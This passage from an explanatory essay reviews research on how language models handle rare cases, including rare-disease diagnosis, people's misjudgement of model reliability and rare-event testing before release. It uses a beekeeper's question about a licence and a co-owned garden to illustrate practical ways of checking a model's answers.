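The middle column covers diseases that are often newly described or badly indexed. A better prompt did not raise the score for them, presumably because it contained no facts about them. Medical sources raised it a great deal, much as retrieval helps with trivia about obscure subjects, and the procedure then doubled it. The procedure helped just as much with the 679 diseases not used to develop it, where the score rose from 25.9 to 59.0 per cent. MINT's extra training carried over far less well to new diseases, so a written procedure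 seems to generalise better than learned associations.

One reason for caution is that the tools include a search of the medical literature and the test cases come from published papers, so a search could find the report on the very patient in question. The last step in the table also added specialised tools, so the procedure can't explain all of the improvement at that step.

Without tools, GPT-5.4 scored 22.9 per cent on Phenopacket Store cases, close to o1-preview's score on Reese and colleagues' much larger set. The two scores suggest that a newer model still needs sources for the most obscure diseases. They don't show that models have stopped improving, because the newer test was designed to include many badly indexed diseases.

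### Patients in hospitals

The gains were much smaller for 515 patients of the Undiagnosed Diseases Network, an American programme for people whose illness remains unexplained after ordinary investigation. GPT-5.3 alone put the right disease first for 16.7 per cent of them, and an adapted version of the procedure raised this to 20.4 per cent. These cases are exceptionally hard, but other hospital records have also proved difficult. DeepRare scored 29 per cent on records from a Boston hospital, about half its average. Eiz AlDin (2026) found in *MIMIC-RD* that leading models did poorly on 145 real patients, and criticised the idealised case reports that most tests use.

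Scores rise sharply when a case includes test results. *RareLens* (2026) reports that GPT-5 put the right disease first in 57.1 per cent of 8,567 cases when it had only the information from a first visit, and in 81.0 per cent once it also had laboratory and imaging findings. A specialised system that combines the suggestions of several models reached 65.5 per cent without these findings and 88.4 per cent with them.

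*Stepwise Diagnostic Evaluation of Chinese Large Language Models* (Wang, Yang and Guo, 2026) found a similar rise with relapsing polychondritis, a rare disease that inflames cartilage. Two models diagnosed about a third of 28 cases correctly at first, then 71 and 79 per cent after they received the examination results. On a common lung disease, the models were right in over 80 per cent of cases from the start. Their errors included the familiar-case mistake of choosing a common disease despite noticing signs of the rare one.

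Most of the other tests make that mistake less likely, because every patient in them has a rare disease. Chimirri and colleagues even told the models that each case was genetic. A doctor meeting a new patient doesn't get that kind of hint. *A Versatile AI Agent for Rare Disease Diagnosis and Risk Gene Prioritization* (2026) reports that even advanced diagnostic models can't tell common diseases from rare ones.

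A model that can't name a patient's rare disease may still pick the right specialist. In *Initial-Visit Specialty Triage in Rare Diseases Using Large Language Models*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) had models choose from 30 specialties, often with more than one acceptable answer. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, with 71.4 per cent right. On 78 published cases, 14 models averaged 59.8 per cent, three nurses 49.1 per cent and three people with no medical training 45.7 per cent.

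Chen and colleagues also tested whether RaDaR helps doctors. They randomly assigned physicians to diagnose five written cases each, using either an internet search alone or a search and RaDaR. Of the 76 who finished, those with RaDaR got 49.4 per cent right and the others 28.0 per cent. But when the physicians with RaDaR were wrong, they were highly confident 65.9 per cent of the time, compared with 27.1 per cent for the others. These figures imply that, per 100 cases, RaDaR added about 21 correct diagnoses but also raised the number of highly confident wrong ones from about 20 to 33.

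## How to check an answer about a rare situation

Even physicians using RaDaR were often highly confident when they were wrong. The beekeeper knows less about law than those physicians know about medicine, so she can't expect to notice a mistake just by reading carefully. A few simple checks can help, partly by correcting habits that lead people to trust a model too much or for the wrong reasons.

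### How people misjudge a model

Nobody can test a model on every question, so people judge it by the answers they have already seen. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call this process the human generalisation function. To measure it, they asked people online to estimate how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. Each person then saw how the model had answered a different question and could revise the estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements on questions from 79 tasks.

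MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people* (2024) reports that participants who saw an answer to one question were much better at predicting whether a person would get another question right than whether a model would. Most randomly paired questions had too little in common to change anyone's estimate. When participants did revise their estimates, they often reasoned as they would about a human expert. For example, after seeing a model solve an economics problem, they became more confident that it could do a sum, but a model with 70 billion weights got it wrong. The same model worked out which position one footballer was playing after a series of swaps, but failed on an almost identical puzzle about her teammate.

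These misjudgements matter most when errors have serious consequences. Vafa and colleagues trained a small program to predict people's expectations, then scored eight models on how well they met those expectations. GPT-4 scored highest when right and wrong answers had equal weight, but lowest when wrong answers had 99 times the weight, because people expected too much of it. However, the eight scores under the heavier weighting ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392, and all these models are now old, so the study is better evidence about people than about which model to choose.

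*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) likewise found that people expect an AI system's abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence that they aren't. The beekeeper knows enough about bees to recognise good advice on hedges, and recognising it could easily lead her to trust a claim about her licence in the same answer.

Longer explanations also make people more confident in a model's answer, but no better at judging whether it is right. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) found this in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, where 301 people read models' answers with explanations and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The participants gave a right answer a higher estimate than a wrong one only about 59 to 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing and 75 to 78 per cent for the models' internal probabilities.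 They gave lower estimates when they read phrases such as "I am not sure", so wording that matches a model's internal confidence can help people judge its answers.

People can learn how far to trust a model if they find out when it was wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed a series of two-choice questions with a model instructed to argue for one of the answers. When they learned the correct answer after each conversation, a model that had always been right persuaded them 67 per cent of the time, and one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21 per cent of the time. Without that feedback, the always-right model persuaded them 38 per cent of the time and the always-wrong model 48 per cent, and the researchers found no reliable difference between the two. These rates don't apply directly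 to an ordinary assistant, which doesn't set out to defend false answers. But the beekeeper also lacks feedback, because she may not learn that the advice about her co-owner was wrong until they have quarrelled.

### Sorting the answer into parts

Suppose a model repeats the earlier advice about the far corner, the tall hedge and unloading beside the lock. This time it adds that the beekeeper only has to keep the other family informed, because she owns half the cottage.

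She can start by sorting these statements by type. The advice about the hedge is a general consideration, which she can compare with any good guide to keeping bees in gardens. The claim about the licence is an arbitrary fact, so she needs to find the licence's terms. The advice about the other family is an inference from her circumstances, so she has to ask whether owning half of a cottage lets her decide alone what happens in a shared garden.

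None of these experiments tested sorting, so the evidence for it is indirect. But models can be good at reasoning and poor at recalling obscure facts, and people tend to assume that one ability implies the other. Sorting at least helps readers avoid trusting the claim about the licence just because the advice about the hedge is good.

Sorting the statements doesn't reveal what the answer left out. If the model never mentioned what to do when someone gets stung easily or reacts badly, there would be no statement to sort. So the beekeeper should also list the circumstances she described and look for each one in the answer. Here the child's allergy is missing, unless the hedge is meant to deal with it.

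### Looking up the facts

The beekeeper should read the licence on the canal company's website or ask the company for a copy. She should read all the terms about animals, storage and unloading, because if she searches only for the model's exact claim, she could miss a rule that was missing from its answer. She should check the deeds for the garden question and ask the child's doctor about the allergy.

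Models' answers often mention evidence without giving users a way to inspect it. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, studied 368,644 exchanges in which a user replied to a checkable claim or recommendation. About 32 per cent of the models' answers appealed to research, experts or other authorities, but only 1.33 per cent contained a web address. The saved conversations may be missing some links, so users may have seen more sources than these figures suggest.

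Users questioned or disputed the answer in 28.7 per cent of the exchanges. That figure includes replies such as "Are you sure?", in which users ask the same model to judge its own claim. Biswas and Lin couldn't see whether anyone followed a link or looked elsewhere, so people may have checked more often than the conversations show.

There is good evidence that sources help people judge a model's answers. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions with a model's answers, some of them wrong. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while clickable sources made them rely more on right answers and less on wrong ones. People also relied less on wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves, but only 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers did so. Checking an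 explanation for contradictions is therefore useful, but finding none is only weak evidence that the answer is right.

A genuine source may not support the claim, so it is important to open it and find the relevant passage. Retrieval improves answers about obscure subjects, but a model with a search tool can still find the terms for a different canal or last year's terms for the right one. Looking up facts also doesn't help with the inference about the co-owner.

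### Changing the decisive detail

To test the inference, the beekeeper can ask the question again, changing only the co-owner to a neighbour across the fence. If the model's only advice about the other family is still to keep them informed, the shared ownership probably had no effect on its first answer. The advice about the hedge should stay much the same, because bees fly over a hedge in the same way whoever owns the ground.

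Tests with altered puzzles have shown that a model can solve the familiar version of a puzzle instead of the one it was given. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) adds evidence from four models tested on altered versions of 100 school mathematics problems, 4,473 versions in all. The stronger models coped well with rewording, which shouldn't change the answer. But all four did badly when a problem contained an impossible premise. They tended to calculate a number instead of pointing out that the problem made no sense. The same models reliably objected when a problem lacked essential information, so a model that notices one important change may miss another.

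The wording of a model's advice varies when it is asked the same question again. The beekeeper can allow for this by also asking the original question twice. If those two answers differ as much as the answers about the co-owner and the neighbour do, she has learned little about how ownership affects the advice.

A change in the advice shows only that the detail had some effect. The model might tell her to consult the co-owner "as a courtesy", which differs from the advice about a neighbour but is still wrong. She also has to suspect that ownership matters before she thinks of changing it. Someone who doesn't know which detail matters can change each one in turn, though this soon becomes tedious.

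### Asking again in a fresh conversation

When a model is asked to reconsider in the same conversation, its earlier answer is still in the prompt, which makes similar advice more likely. The beekeeper should instead open a new conversation, describe her situation without the first answer, and compare the results. If one answer says she needs the co-owner's consent and another says she doesn't, at least one is wrong.

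*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures how consistently models answer easy questions. The test has 136 families of four closely related questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. At least three of four people had to solve the original question in each family. The researchers chose questions that some model had already got wrong, so the failure rates are higher than for easy questions in general.

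Each model answered every question six times. From these answers, the researchers calculated the chance that four attempts at each of the four questions would all be right:

chance of 16 right answers = C(c₁, 4)/15 × C(c₂, 4)/15 × C(c₃, 4)/15 × C(c₄, 4)/15

Here c₁ is the number of right answers to the first question, C(c₁, 4) is the number of ways to choose four of them, and 15 is the number of ways to choose four from six. This standard is strict, because a single wrong answer out of 24 lowers a model's score for that family from 1 to 1/3.

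The middle columns below follow from the published scores.

| | Right on a single try | Wrong at least once in four tries | Wrong in all four tries | Right in all 16 tries across a family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 2.5% | 2.1% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 4.4% | 2.1% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 5.1% | 2.0% | 83.4% |
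| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 6.2% | 3.0% | 80.5% |

These five models, the best of the 18 tested, got 96 to 98 per cent right on a single try but averaged 86 per cent on the stricter measure. If every attempt had an independent 97 per cent chance of being right, a model would get 16 in a row 61 per cent of the time. The models did much better because their errors clustered on particular questions. This clustering also makes repetition a weaker check. When GPT-6.2 Astra got a question wrong at least once in four tries, it usually got it wrong all four times.

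Success on a similar question was only slightly reassuring. When one of the 12 best models failed within a family of four similar questions, it usually failed on only one and answered the other three correctly every time. So a model that answers the beekeeper's altered question well may still have answered her original question badly.

The exam differs from her problem because its questions have definite answers and 73 per cent of the wrong answers came from misreading images. The leading models did better on text questions. About 8 per cent of the wrong answers came from solving a familiar version of the question or accepting a false premise, which is closer to the risk she faces.

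A model that is wrong every time may still give different wrong answers, which would alert her. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied the more worrying case, in which a model's main answer and 15 further samples all contain the same error. Among nine models, the larger ones made fewer errors that varied between attempts, but not fewer errors that stayed the same. A method that treats agreement as a sign of truth was about as bad as guessing at detecting these repeated errors, and sometimes worse.

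Asking a different model the same question may help. Tan and colleagues found that when Qwen2.5-14B consistently gave a wrong answer, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error in only 9.6 per cent of cases. Those are older models, and Kelly and colleagues found that current ones often fail on the same questions. In one family, 15 of 18 models failed the same version. They may have given different wrong answers, so a second model could still disagree with the first, but its answer wouldn't necessarily be right. Two models could also agree only because both have learned the usual advice about neighbours.

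### Asking which case the answer rests on

The beekeeper can also ask which familiar situation the advice comes from and how hers differs. A useful reply would be that the advice comes from disputes between neighbours, and her case differs because the child's parent owns half the garden. She can check this against what she knows about the cottage, then ask what the difference changes.

This may reveal a hidden assumption, but the reply isn't a reliable record of how the model reached its first answer. Kim and colleagues point out that a model's explanation gives reasons why an answer is supposed to be correct, and these may not be what led the model to produce it. A model could name disputes between neighbours simply because they are the obvious comparison.

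In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions, first without its explanation and then with it. The explanations raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent. Although the experiment tested explanations in general rather than this particular question, it gives the beekeeper good reason to distrust any reassurance she feels after a clear reply.

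She should use the reply to decide what to check next. If it mentions consent, she can ask the co-owner or a solicitor. If it names no difference even though she knows of one, she should check which parts of the original advice depend on the other family being only neighbours.

### Testing for failures before release

A company that offers a model to the public can't check every answer individually. Suppose it tests 3,000 requests and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of this result is

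(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰

If a model fails each test independently with probability p, its chance of passing all 3,000 tests is (1 − p)^3,000. This chance is 5 per cent when p is about 0.1 per cent, so 0.1 per cent is the approximate 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate. If the rate were higher, more than 95 per cent of 3,000-test runs would include at least one failure. At 10 million requests a day, a rate of 0.1 per cent would mean 10,000 failures a day. The true rate may be much lower, but 3,000 successful tests can't establish that.

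If n tests produce no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is roughly 3/n. At ten million requests a day, lowering that bound to one failure a day would take 30 million successful tests. The bound applies only if the test requests resemble the real ones. A company that tested only questions about neighbours would have no bound on its failure rate for questions about co-owners.

Random testing produces mostly ordinary outputs. According to *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026), estimating the rate of something that happens once in 100,000 answers may take about a million samples. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026), presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning, describes a way to make rare outputs more common during testing and then correct for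 the increase.

Suppose p(x) is the probability that the model normally produces output x, and q(x) is its probability under the biased sampling. Then

true rate = average over biased samples of [f(x) × p(x)/q(x)]

where f(x) is 1 for a failure and 0 for anything else. If a failure normally happens once in 100,000 outputs and the bias makes it happen once in 10, each failure counts for only 1/10,000. A thousand biased samples would contain about 100 failures, and 100 × 1/10,000 ÷ 1,000 gives the original rate of 1 in 100,000. This simple version assumes that the bias raises every failure's probability by the same factor.

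To produce the biased samples, Dorman and colleagues cut an output at some point and have the model write a new ending. A rule then accepts or rejects the new version, favouring outputs that score higher on whatever they are looking for. They repeat this many times with several strengths of bias and combine the results to estimate the ordinary probabilities.

Researchers tested the method on a model with 8 million weights that writes children's stories, and looked for text that was unusually hard to read. Using about as many generated tokens as 4.2 million ordinary samples, the method could estimate probabilities orders of magnitude smaller than ordinary sampling could. It also revealed a failure in which the model repeated the syllable "ru" dozens of times. The estimates for the rarest outputs were less stable and are probably reliable only to within an order of magnitude.

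This works best when a program can score each output and the score rises gradually as outputs get closer to the failure. Readability has such a score, but there is no obvious one for the error of treating a co-owner as a neighbour. A company would need a reliable substitute, and a poor one could lead the search away from the errors that matter.

Liu and colleagues leave the model's probabilities unchanged. Their method pauses several answers partway through, copies the promising ones and drops some of the others. Each copy carries a share of the original probability, so the final estimate is correct on average.

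Both methods estimate how often a model produces a rare output from a given prompt. The beekeeper's problem is different because her prompt is rare, and a wrong answer to it may be quite likely. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, address part of this problem by measuring the chance of a bad output for each of many prompts. They then use the highest of these chances to predict the highest chance in a much larger set of prompts. In tests of misuse, forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true figure 86 per cent of the time. However, they assume that both sets of prompts come from the same source.

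A company should therefore collect unusual requests deliberately, including some where a single detail reverses the usual advice. It can run each request several times alongside close variants, as Kelly and colleagues did, and have people who know the subject judge the answers. Rare-event methods can then estimate how often the model fails on those requests, but they can't supply situations nobody thought to include.

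### When an unchecked answer is good enough

Checking takes time, and many answers don't justify it. Suppose that acting on a right answer is worth 1 and acting on a wrong one costs α. As with the penalties for wrong answers in tests, acting is worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above

α/(1 + α)

Vafa and colleagues use the same threshold for deciding when to rely on a model. If a mistake does 99 times as much harm as a right answer does good, the threshold is 99 per cent, which is higher than the best single-try score on the easy questions in Humanity's First Exam.

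An answer above the 90 per cent threshold may still be worth checking. If it has a 95 per cent chance of being right and a mistake would lose 9 points, the expected loss from mistakes is 0.05 × 9, or 0.45 points. A phone call that would reveal any error is therefore worthwhile if making it loses only 0.1 points.

The beekeeper won't know the exact chance that an answer is right, but she can judge how much harm a mistake would do and whether she could undo it. If the far corner turns out to be too shady, she can move the hives, so she can reasonably take a model's suggestion about shade without checking. She should read the licence herself, because that takes a few minutes and a mistake could put her in breach of it. She can't undo a severe allergic reaction, so she should leave the hives where they are until she has spoken to the child's parent and the family has asked the doctor.
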